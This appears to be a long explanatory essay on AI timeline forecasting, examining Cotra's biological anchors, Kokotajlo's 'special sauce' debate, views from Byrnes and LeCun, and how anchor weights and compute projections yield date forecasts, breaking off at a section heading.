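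Whether animals or machines fly more efficiently depends on the measure and on which machines are in the sample. The first version of the study, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), didn't include the Zephyr, and the best animal beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight on mass times distance. Katja Grace, who edited the study, wrote in *flights of wonder* (2020) that "Evolution mostly won". In 2022 the researchers added the Zephyr, which is about 50 times better than the albatross on that measure, though the butterfly still wins on distance alone by a factor of about 200. AI Impacts calls these results weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could do, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for efficiency. The study also compares finished designs,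 so it isn't evidence about how soon inventors succeed after reaching a natural benchmark.

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay suggested other cases, including nuclear fusion, where the natural example is the Sun. Someone making Shorty's argument about fusion would say that temperature and pressure are the key variables and that stronger magnets will solve the remaining problems. Nobody has built a working power station, which may suggest that the real obstacle was control, a kind of special sauce. Another commenter, who follows the field but is not an expert, expected control to matter less in the long run than temperature and pressure. An ounce of the Sun would produce very little power even under perfect control, so a power station needs more extreme conditions than the Sun's. If that is right, Shorty's argument uses the right variables for fusion but the wrong natural benchmark. A forecaster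 could make the same mistake about AI by correctly focusing on size and training time but wrongly using a brain and a lifetime as the amounts needed.

The same commenter thought that tiny self-replicating robots, whose natural counterpart is the living cell, were a better counterexample. Even with a printer that could place every atom exactly, engineers wouldn't have a design to print. Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't sure whether scale can replace understanding in general, but he believed it can in AI, where developers can make the network larger or use the extra compute to search for a better design.

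Flight may also have been an unusually easy problem. As another reader noted, insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, but only one species has evolved human-level intelligence. This is evidence that intelligence is the harder problem, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the brain looks, so the argument from evolution's habits doesn't rebut it. The evidence is weak, though, if humans prevented any rivals from evolving it, as Shulman suggests.

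### How special sauce relates to the anchors

In a note to the essay, Kokotajlo describes the amount of special sauce needed as very similar to Cotra's training requirement. When a commenter couldn't see the similarity, he explained that people can get special sauce by searching for it with compute, having new insights or copying the brain. He said the requirement leaves only the search, because it holds algorithms at their 2020 level. He compared this to measuring the distance to Edinburgh by how long a helicopter would take to get there.

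The commenter instead took Cotra to mean that the algorithms of 2020 train a network whose architecture, or basic layout, is already chosen. Training could then find special sauce only in the network's weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections), not in a new architecture. Kokotajlo said he hadn't read the report this way and ought to reread it.

Cotra's report doesn't fully support either of them. The training requirement allows two to five years for experiments, which would give researchers time to try new architectures or borrow an idea from neuroscience. The search in her evolution anchor also changes the brain's layout as well as what it learns. The commenter's reading is therefore too narrow, but the helicopter comparison leaves out those years of human work. The limit to weights may also matter less than it seems, because weights can store a way of learning as well as facts,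 as the long-horizon anchor assumes.

Special sauce is an amount of design, whereas the training requirement is the compute it takes to get that design with particular people and methods. The same missing feature could cost almost nothing if a researcher thinks of it in an afternoon, about 1e38 FLOP if a network has to acquire it from tasks that last a year, or 1e41 if researchers have no better method than natural selection. An estimate of special sauce therefore can't be turned into FLOP until somebody specifies how researchers will find it. Together, the amount and the method determine which anchor is relevant:

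| Anchor | What it assumes about special sauce |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Researchers can supply most of what evolution built into the brain, and about a thousand times more compute makes up for the rest |
| Neural network, short horizon | An ordinary large network needs little of it, because far more data can take its place |
| Neural network, medium and long horizon | Training on longer tasks has to find it, mainly in the form of a better way to learn |
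| Genome | It is about as compact as the genome, and training can find it efficiently |
| Evolution | Finding it takes a search about as wasteful as natural selection |

Shorty's forecast is closest to the lifetime anchor, whose median is 1e28 FLOP. If Longs is right and people have to search for special sauce as evolution did, training could take around 1e41 FLOP. Two forecasters can therefore agree that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and still disagree by thirteen orders of magnitude about training compute.

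## A few orders of magnitude of search, or major new insights?

Researchers could find the special sauce for transformative AI by using compute to search for it, by having new ideas, or by copying the brain. Only the search can be estimated in FLOP. If it takes a few orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, companies may soon be able to afford it. If it takes nearly as much as evolution did, they will have to rely on new ideas or neuroscience, and chip prices are a poor guide to when those advances will come.

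Neuroscientists can't yet supply a design to copy. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. There are dozens of theories of what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and none has led to a useful simulation. A former neuroscientist in an online discussion, however, was 97% confident that the Blue Brain Project, a detailed simulation of brain tissue, had already captured whatever makes the brain intelligent. It would be hard to tell who is right, because even a perfect copy would start out knowing as little as a newborn. If it failed a test, the cause could be a flaw in the copy or poor teaching.

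### What a modest search would have to achieve

The evolution anchor, at 1e41 FLOP, is 17 orders of magnitude above the raw figure of 1e24 FLOP for one lifetime. A search using three to six orders of magnitude more compute than one lifetime could run a brain-sized network through 1,000 to a million lifetimes. It would have to be 11 to 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution to find what evolution found.

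| Search budget (FLOP) | Lifetimes it pays for | Efficiency needed, compared with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1,000 | 1e14 times |
| 1e30 | 1 million | 1e11 times |
| 1e35 | 100 billion | 1 million times |
| 1e41 | 1e17 | the same |

The largest training runs of 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, come just below the top row. All these figures assume that one attempt takes 1e24 FLOP. If an attempt takes 1e28 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, then 1,000 to a million attempts take 1e31 to 1e34 FLOP, and the search has to be only 7 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution. This requirement is lower because each attempt uses 10,000 times as much compute.

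Eleven orders of magnitude is a huge gap, but much of the compute evolution used may be avoidable. Suppose researchers could ignore every branch of animal life except the human one, which would cut the total to about 1e38 FLOP. Suppose they could also judge a design by training a network a thousandth of the brain's size for a thousandth of a lifetime, so that each test took a millionth of the compute. Together these shortcuts would save nine orders of magnitude, and better methods would have to save the other two to five. Nobody knows whether either shortcut would work.

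Gradient descent is far less wasteful than natural selection. Engineers can also work out why a design failed, and they can start from networks that already recognise objects and write fluent text.

A good starting point may not save enough compute by itself. In one discussion, someone asked how many chimpanzees it would take to breed a species as intelligent as humans, and suggested that a search might be feasible if the answer was less than a trillion. The human and chimpanzee lines split roughly six million years ago. If a million human ancestors were alive at any time since then, each with at most a modern brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, they performed up to 2e35 FLOP, or 200 billion lifetimes of computation. A search limited to a million lifetimes would have to be up to 200,000 times as efficient as evolution was over those six million years.

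Kokotajlo argues that more parameters and training time could also make a working design easier to find, though he doesn't claim that they would make a bad design work. If a brain-sized network trained for a lifetime proves too hard to get right, he suggests making it ten times bigger and training it for ten times as long, then doing the same again if necessary.

This is plausible, but each round multiplies the compute needed per attempt by about 100. With 1e30 FLOP, researchers could make a million attempts at the original size, 10,000 after one round, or one after three. A modest compute budget therefore allows a wide search or much larger networks, but not both.

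Tests on small networks use little compute, but they have a drawback too. A search that relied only on them could easily have missed the value of the transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. One estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer from an older type of network, the LSTM.

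### A trillion times more compute

In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment to find out how much people think compute can do without new ideas. Every computer becomes 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016, with memory to match, so a project like AlphaStar gets 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. He then asked how likely it is that somebody builds transformative AI by the end of 2020. The answer is roughly the probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough with the methods of 2020. He described five projects that might succeed:

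- **OmegaStar** is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It learns all 30,000 games in an online store, which takes about 1e34 FLOP, and then trains on text and video from the internet.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has 1e17 parameters. People build a library of small tasks that it can do, and combine them into a kind of bureaucracy in which some copies divide up the work and others check it. An evolutionary search then improves the bureaucracy.
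- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a simulated world. Its budget is a millionth of Cotra's estimate for the evolution anchor, so it has to be a million times more efficient.
- **Skunkworks** runs engineering simulations in far more detail and searches through 1,000 generations of designs for things like rocket engines.
- **Neuromorph** simulates a scanned brain, filling in unknown details at random within biological limits. It runs 100,000 brains for a simulated year each, keeps adjusting the details, and repeats this for 100,000 generations.

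Kokotajlo thought each of these would probably lead to something transformative, and put the overall chance at 90%. He would have said 99% from the arguments alone. He read Cotra's graph as implying about 50%. After talking with people who disagreed, he lowered his estimate to 80%, mainly because networks might stop improving as they grow, or transformative work might require training on very long tasks.

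One reviewer objected that the examples describe how researchers would spend the compute but not what they would get for it. Researchers could have run a small version of Amp on GPT-3's budget, and Kokotajlo gives no reason to think the larger version would cross an important threshold. Kokotajlo accepted that he could have argued more for the results. He left this out partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI.

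Amp's budget also depends on the very generous assumption that each step of its search uses only one token. The search runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million steps each, over 50,000 generations, or 2.5e17 steps in total. A model with 1e17 parameters needs about 2e17 FLOP to process one token, so the search would take 5e34 FLOP at one token per step. As a commenter pointed out, real steps would use many more tokens. At 1,000 tokens per step, the search would take 5e37 FLOP, or 500 times the whole budget.

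Another commenter applied Neuromorph to a nematode with 302 neurons, and estimated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3e17 FLOP and cost $3. The commenter asked why, if the method works, nobody had made a convincing artificial worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify every cell individually. He added that a genetic search published in 2005 had produced some wormlike behaviour, and that researchers who want to understand real worms have little reason to build something that merely acts like one. The commenter still expected some unforeseen detail to ruin such a project, since people discover these problems only by trying. An aerospace engineer made a related point about Skunkworks, which was that simulations in that field often lack experimental data, such as how fuel sloshes in zero gravity,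 and faster computers don't provide it.

Someone can accept Kokotajlo's 80% without expecting a modest search to succeed, because 1e35 FLOP is enough for 100 billion lifetimes. He said he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, though not with three. Six would give each project 1e29 FLOP, or 100,000 lifetimes, and most of his examples would then look much weaker. Crystal Nights would have to be 12 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution. Neuromorph could simulate only 10,000 brain-years instead of ten billion, and OmegaStar might use all its compute on its first game. At that level, the case rests mainly on larger language models, whose results improve predictably with scale, and on less compute-intensive search methods that he doesn't describe.

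### The argument from data efficiency

The best case for needing new insights is about how little data people need. Kokotajlo, who doesn't accept the conclusion, wrote out a version inspired by Cotra:

1. Transformative work, such as running a company or designing chips, requires learning from experience about as efficiently as a person. A slower learner would make too many expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them.
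2. Researchers have tried for decades to build machines that learn this efficiently, and have failed.
3. Networks need less data as they get bigger, but on current trends they will still need more than people do after another few orders of magnitude.
4. Searching for a better design would take a budget more like evolution's.
5. Efficient learning shouldn't require a network the size of a brain. If decades of work on small networks haven't achieved it, another decade with large ones probably won't either.

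If all five premises are true, transformative AI is probably decades away. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument, but he chose the premises because they sounded plausible, didn't check them, and suspected that some were false.

The first premise is convincing for learning on the job, but much less so for training. A developer can train a model once on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and then run as many copies as it likes, so the amount of training data hardly matters to customers. The copies would still have to learn each new job, but they could pool what they learn, so that 1,000 copies working for a month would gather 1,000 months of experience. Pooling would help a lot in sales or programming, where similar situations keep coming up, but less with one company's strategy, since the company may face a given strategic decision only once.

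Researchers have made more progress than the second premise suggests. In the grammar tests described earlier, ELC-BERT beat GPT-2 after reading a tenth as much text. Both models were small, so the result also counts against the fifth premise in its strict form. The transformer counts against the fifth premise too, because its advantage grows with scale. A design for efficient learning might likewise look unremarkable in a small network but work well in a large one.

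There is little direct evidence for the third premise. Frank found that language models, unlike children, didn't learn words faster as they learned more of them, but his models were small and trained on at most 24 million words. Larger models train on far more text, but they may not have needed all of it.

In the fourth premise, evolution is the only alternative to human invention. But a search that people guide, using gradients and short tests, could take far less compute than evolution did, although nobody has shown that it could take 11 orders of magnitude less. So the argument is a good reason to expect AI to have difficulty with jobs that must be learned quickly from few examples, but it doesn't show that solving this problem will take decades.

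### How likely is it that no search would work?

Jennifer Lin, who writes online as jylin04, is more pessimistic than Cotra about search. In her 2022 review of Cotra's report, she objects that programmers might leave the right kind of brain out of a simulated evolution. She also doubts that the network designs of 2022 would scale to general intelligence, partly because a simple feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, has no memory to use while it works on a problem. She grants that this limitation doesn't apply to every algorithm available in 2020. It has also become less of a worry for language models, which now write out long chains of intermediate steps and refer back to them.

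In the discussion under Lin's review, Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as a difference over whether the brain has some special design that lies outside the space of current algorithms, and that researchers imitating evolution would miss even with 1e44 FLOP. He said that Lin found this about 50% likely, that Cotra gave it 10%, and that he thought even 5% was generous. Lin agreed with the description. She added that the anchors may barely influence people who expect the brain to contain a lot of special sauce, and that she would like to see more work on estimating how much it contains.

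Her position makes a large difference to the forecast, while Kokotajlo's makes very little. Cotra's 10% leaves 90% to share among her anchors, and about 50% of her total probability is below 1e35 FLOP. If the other anchors keep their relative weights, then:

*with 50% on the hypothesis: 0.5 × (0.50 / 0.90) ≈ 28% below 1e35 FLOP*

*with 5% on the hypothesis: 0.5 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 53% below 1e35 FLOP.*

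Kokotajlo's answer of 80% to 90% must therefore come almost entirely from how he weights the anchors. None of the three supported their number with a measurement. Kokotajlo appealed to the history of AI and what is known about the brain, but he too thought the dispute came down to different intuitions.

### A missing algorithm

Byrnes thinks that current systems lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people have. His evidence is that the whole design of the brain has to fit in the genome, and that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. People then used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, though it had not evolved for any of them. He believes that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections, and that somebody will eventually work out how it works.

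Byrnes expects the resulting AI to need a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so this comes to 2e22, or a fiftieth of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 1e15 FLOP/s each, could do this in about three weeks. He guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away. He thinks that once the new approach shows any sign of leading to general intelligence, researchers will need no more than about 30 person-years to take it far beyond human ability.

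These figures rest mostly on his own views about how the brain works, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He also declines to argue for his belief that language models will never get there. One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that hugely profitable inventions rarely arrive long after they become possible, but gives examples such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, which remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may turn out to be elegant.

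According to the longest reply to the essay, a new approach might appear but would probably work badly at first. Early versions might take 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, and developers would combine them with language models to make them useful sooner. The reply cites language models themselves, whose core ideas would fit in a 30-page guide but still took years of work to develop this far. If early versions do need 1,000 times the brain's compute, training one for a human lifetime would take about 1e27 FLOP, twice as much as the largest training runs of 2025. Compute would then still matter for some years after the discovery.

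Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so anyone who understood the main idea could fill in the rest quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he also argues that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on large amounts of data and compute, so the same wouldn't happen with a brain-like algorithm. Recent history supports the reply he is answering, and his own argument depends on a discovery whose nature nobody knows.

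### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and co-founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, told a podcast in 2025 that scaling language models wouldn't be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He was blunter in a January 2026 interview, saying that the industry was heading for a dead end, according to a summary in NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). In April he told an audience at Brown University that the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in the hope that language models would reach human level rested on "complete BS".

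Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action, so that it can compare possible actions before choosing one. He argues that almost no current AI agents can make such predictions, and that learning to do so will require video, audio and sensor data as well as text. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he expects that within five years researchers will, at best, be on a good path to human-level intelligence.

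LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. At a conference later in 2026, he acknowledged that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless for signals such as industrial video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He thinks this is why nobody has a fully self-driving car or a robot that does the housework. But Cotra's transformative model is a remote worker, and research or management done at a computer may not require the skills of a household robot. His evidence therefore counts more against human-level AI in his sense than against transformative AI. He also has a stake in the outcome, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

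### Needing an insight and saving compute

People who say that AI needs new insights may mean that no affordable amount of compute will be enough without them, which suggests later dates than a compute-based forecast gives. Or they may mean that an insight would greatly reduce the compute required, which could bring the date forward. The two claims are compatible, and Byrnes makes both. LeCun makes the first and, in these talks, gives no figure for compute.

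If an insight is required, the earliest date for transformative AI is

*the later of (the year somebody has the insight) and (the year somebody can afford the compute still needed).*

If it isn't required, developers could also get there by compute alone, and the date is whichever route finishes first. The possible combinations are:

| | The insight leaves the compute requirement high | The insight cuts it enormously |
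|---|---|---|
| **Insight required** | Later than a compute-based forecast, unless the insight comes in time | The insight alone sets the date, which could be early or late |
| **Insight not required** | The compute-based forecast stands | Earlier, if the insight comes first |

Byrnes belongs in the top right. A training run of 2e22 FLOP was affordable even before 2020, so on his view forecasters can no longer use trends in chip prices and spending to predict the date. His range of 5 to 25 years, or 2030 to 2050, is mostly earlier than the median of just after 2050 in Cotra's original forecast. So a forecaster can reject the idea that scaling is enough and still expect transformative AI sooner than one who accepts it.

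A commenter on Kokotajlo's thought experiment considered the opposite view, that current methods are already close to the best possible. This would suggest earlier dates for transformative AI because no breakthrough is needed, but it would also mean that none could speed up progress. The commenter gave this view about a 15% chance, mainly because almost all published improvements seem to make little difference in practice or at large scale.

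### Are reasoning models an insight?

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained since 2024 by rewarding the final result of a long chain of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and attributes this to reasoning models. A change of method therefore seems to have produced faster progress than the earlier scaling trend would have. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* makes the same case, crediting this kind of training with abilities in advanced mathematics, programming and the use of software tools that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

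There is also a good case for counting reasoning models as scaling. Their basic ingredients were not new, and Cotra had suggested something similar in 2020. Scale was also necessary, because a model that never produces a right answer can't learn from being rewarded for right answers. The first reasoning models came out about four years after GPT-3, within the two to five years of experiments that the training requirement allows. For the anchors, then, reasoning models are the kind of improvement that researchers with 2020 methods could have been expected to find.

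It is still unclear whether a larger insight is needed. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that this training was inefficient, and that its results were more uneven and less general than people had expected. Someone who believes special sauce is missing would have predicted roughly that. But a modest idea combined with a lot of compute also produced abilities that earlier models lacked, as Shorty would have predicted. A better test would be whether a model can become good at an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, without having trained on thousands of similar tasks.

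Older improvements are just as hard to divide into insight and scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of work by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that what looks like a steady stream of ideas may mostly reflect growing compute, because the most valuable ideas bring larger gains in larger runs, though the transformer still had to be invented. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence that past progress is an unreliable guide to the future. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues, from experience rather than detailed measurements, that better data may also explain a large share of the gains. If so, some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress involved neither a new algorithm nor a larger training run.

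### What automated search has found

Automated search can find designs that people miss. An evolutionary program designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft in 2006. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed by conventional methods. The evolved antennas also took about three person-months of work instead of five.

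More recently, researchers have used automated search to find better algorithms. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also sped up part of the software used to train DeepMind's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. Another DeepMind program, described later that year, discovered a new rule for reinforcement learning by measuring how well many game-playing agents learned. The rule beat the best ones designed by people on a standard set of Atari games.

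The Atari result is closest to what a search for special sauce would have to do, because the program found a way of learning and not just a faster calculation. It shows that such a search can succeed with far less compute than evolution used. But games give a score within minutes, and the antennas and matrix methods were also quick to check. No quick test can show whether a new design would learn to manage a company or do original science, and a test on small networks could miss a design that works only at scale. A 1% saving is also tiny next to the orders of magnitude that separate the anchors.

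Language models might improve the search by proposing better candidates than random mutation does. Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, as useful as good programming software but unable to find the new approach by themselves. The reply to his essay predicts that AI will automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. If that happens, the distinction between searching with compute and having new ideas will mostly disappear, because compute will run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

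## How Cotra combined six hypotheses into one distribution

Nobody can yet show which of the six anchors is right, and their medians run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. Cotra doesn't choose between them. She gives each one a weight and adds up their distributions to make a single distribution, called a mixture. For any amount of compute C, the mixture gives the probability that C would have been enough to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms:

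*P(C is enough) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(C).*

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Fᵢ(C) is the probability that C is enough if that anchor is right. Suppose there were only two anchors, with weights of 60% and 40%. If C were certain to be enough under the first and had a 25% chance of being enough under the second, the combined probability would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%.

### The weights

A weight is Cotra's probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute falls where that anchor predicts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised a draft of her report for the Alignment Newsletter, describes it as the probability that, of all the routes that work, the anchor's route needs the least compute. Only one route can need the least, so the weights, including one for the possibility that every anchor is too low, must add up to 100%. Cotra interprets the anchors broadly. She would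 count the medium-horizon anchor as correct if researchers succeeded with an amount of compute in the middle of its range, even if their method looked nothing like the one she describes.

Cotra first thinks about how much compute would be enough. She puts about a 90% chance on the amount in the evolution anchor or less, and about an 80% chance on the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less. She then decides how much of the 80% to give to the anchors with lower compute estimates. The long-horizon anchor gets the rest of the 80%, and the evolution anchor gets the roughly 10 percentage points between 80% and 90%.

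| Hypothesis | Weight | Cotra's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | Companies could already have afforded part of this range, and models usually need far more examples than people do |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | Substitute rewards, breaking up tasks and transfer from short skills might shorten the horizon greatly, and several researchers thought that learning to predict what comes next could account for most of the cost |
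| Genome | 10% | A genome-like design is unlikely to appear quickly, but the genome may indicate how much of the training has to be long |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | Shortcuts seem more likely to shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | The rest of the 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | The difference between 90% and 80% |
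| All anchors too low | 10% | Even as much compute as evolution used might not be enough with 2020 methods |

Cotra's text gives 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one. Shah's summary reports these figures correctly, but Epoch AI's guide swaps them.

Cotra gave the long horizon only 15% because she thought something that needs less compute would probably work too, not because she expected such training to fail. She called this anchor the "naive" default, and a cautious one, because it assumes an ordinary network somewhat larger than the brain, with no shortcuts. The estimate could still be too low if gradient descent got stuck on poor solutions, or if a transformative model had to be orders of magnitude larger than a brain. She saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Gradient descent had already produced models that could handle language, and if those models were slow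 to learn new skills, they may have been too small. By her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which seemed to her roughly consistent with how they performed.

### Why past training runs count as evidence

Cotra makes an economic argument against the lifetime anchor, and she applies it to all the anchors before combining them. If an affordable training run had been enough to produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it by 2020, or at least built models with a massive economic impact.

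The adjustment has three parts:

- She reduces the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, to about zero.
- Between 1e23 and 1e27, she keeps a share that rises steadily with each order of magnitude. A requirement of 1e24 keeps 25% of its original probability, 1e25 keeps 50%, and 1e26 keeps 75%.
- Above 1e27, which would have cost $10 billion, she changes nothing.

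She then rescales each distribution so that its probabilities add up to 100% again. This approximates Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each requirement by the chance of seeing no transformative AI if that requirement were true.

The adjustment removes 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'. Rescaling then brings each anchor's total back to 100%, so Cotra accounts for the loss separately when she sets the weights. A 30% loss should reduce an anchor's odds relative to an anchor that lost nothing by a factor of about 1.4, but she describes the reduction for the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two. She chose that anchor's 5% weight by judgement, not from this calculation, so it's hard to say whether the difference affected the weight.

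The evidence is weaker than the cut-off at 1e23 suggests. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play one video game, so its run doesn't show what the same compute could have achieved on broader tasks. Nobody had trained anything near 1e26 FLOP by 2020, so at that level the argument depends on companies knowing what a training run of that size could achieve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn calls the adjustment "too radical". He didn't expect a model like GPT-5 to be transformative but thought it was possible.

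The adjustment barely affects four of the six anchors, so the dispute matters little for most of the mixture. The adjustment mainly lowers the probability of transformative AI in the first few years. The cut-off applies only to 2020 algorithms, and Cotra allows that better algorithms could eventually bring the requirement below 1e23.

### A worked mixture

The simplest version of the mixture places each anchor exactly at its median, so that any smaller budget fails and any larger one succeeds:

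- At 1e30 FLOP, a budget meets only the lifetime anchor, so the probability is 5%.
- At 1e35, it also meets the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which gives 5 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 65%.
- At 1e40, it meets the long-horizon anchor as well, which gives 80%.

Suppose someone is more optimistic about short tasks and moves ten percentage points from the long horizon to the short one, giving the short horizon 30% and the long horizon 5%. The probability at 1e35 rises to 75%. The probabilities at 1e30 and 1e40 stay at 5% and 80%, because 1e30 is too little for either anchor and 1e40 is enough for both.

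This version leaves out the uncertainty within each anchor. A budget equal to an anchor's median has a 50% chance of being enough under that anchor, and a much smaller budget still has some chance. To include this uncertainty, we can model each anchor's requirement as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an illustrative standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Cotra's own curves vary in width, and some are lopsided.

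| Budget (FLOP) | Anchors at their medians | After moving ten points | Anchors spread out | After moving ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 5% | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 1e35 | 65% | 75% | 50% | 57% |
| 1e40 | 80% | 80% | 79% | 81% |

Spreading out the anchors almost triples the probability at 1e30. Half of the new total comes from the short-horizon anchor, whose median is ten times the budget. At 1e35, the probability falls from 65% to 50%, mainly because the medium-horizon median is just below the budget, so only slightly more than half of that anchor's weight counts. Moving ten points of weight now has some effect at every budget, and it lowers the median of the whole mixture from about 1e35 to about 1e34 FLOP.

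Cotra's choice of weights has a fairly small effect on the result. If each anchor had 15%, leaving 10% for the possibility that all are too low, the spread-out version would give 20%, 50% and 76%. The middle figure is the same as with her weights, and the largest difference is at 1e30. Her reasons for preferring some anchors to others therefore mostly affect the probability of early dates.

### From compute to dates

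To turn the mixture into a forecast, Cotra uses a single estimate for each year of how much compute a developer could afford. The probability for that year is the share of the mixture below that estimate.

Cotra sets the speed of algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. Her reason, which Rose Hadshar quotes in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, is that researchers should have less room to lower a compute requirement that is already low. She therefore assumes that the lifetime anchor's requirement halves only every 3.5 years and can fall by about two orders of magnitude at most.

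A rough calculation for 2050 shows how the inputs fit together:

- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. If the US economy grows by 3% a year, that is about $500 billion in 2050.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, or 12 times between 2020 and 2050. A dollar then buys about 4e20 FLOP, up from 1e17, so the largest run uses 2e32.
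- If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, they contribute a further factor of about 1,000. Effective compute is then 2e35 FLOP.

In the spread-out version of the mixture, 2e35 FLOP has a 52% chance of being enough. Cotra's full model gives about 47%. In that model, unlike in this calculation, progress slows as each input approaches its limit.

The full model gives about an 8% chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2030. The probability reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052, and about 78% by 2100. It cannot exceed 90%, because Cotra assumes that if every anchor is too low, nobody will build transformative AI this century. Her graph includes a curve for this possibility, but its position is arbitrary and doesn't affect the dates.

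These are the dates at which the compute becomes affordable, and transformative AI could arrive earlier or later. Hobbhahn guesses that building the model and putting it to use could take up to four more years. Cotra thinks her model overstates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when a lack of data, engineering problems or regulation could cause delays, and understates it later in the century, when researchers will probably have found cheaper ways to build it. She guesses that the two errors roughly cancel out around 2052, and rounds her median to 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that by 2026 a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

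Cotra also worked out the most conservative and most aggressive forecasts that she thought someone could reasonably defend. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a critique of Karnofsky's use of her report, collects the figures:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

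Shah's summary, based on an earlier draft, gives 2080 for the conservative median. A commenter on the critique points out that the range isn't a formal confidence interval, so it doesn't give a probability that the true value lies inside it. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, the early end of this range.

### Weights as judgements

Cotra says that how the 90% is divided among the anchors is more debatable than the 90% itself, and depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. Her reasons support a rough ranking, with the medium horizon first and the lifetime anchor last, but they don't determine the percentages. For example, no measurement shows that the medium horizon should get 30% rather than 20%.

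Cotra considers a wide range of weights defensible. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would work, but she could see someone putting it closer to a third. If the weights on all five anchors up to the long horizon shrank in proportion, the probability at 1e35 FLOP in the simplest version would fall from 65% to 27%. Two people with the same evidence could therefore both choose weights Cotra considers reasonable and differ by more than a factor of two on the probability that a given amount of compute is enough.

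The division into six hypotheses is also partly a choice. Cotra describes the boundaries between short, medium and long horizons as somewhat arbitrary. The three neural network hypotheses together receive 65% of the probability. Someone who started with a single neural network anchor might have given it less, because people often assign more probability to a possibility when they see it split into several named cases.

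### Roodman's objection to averaging

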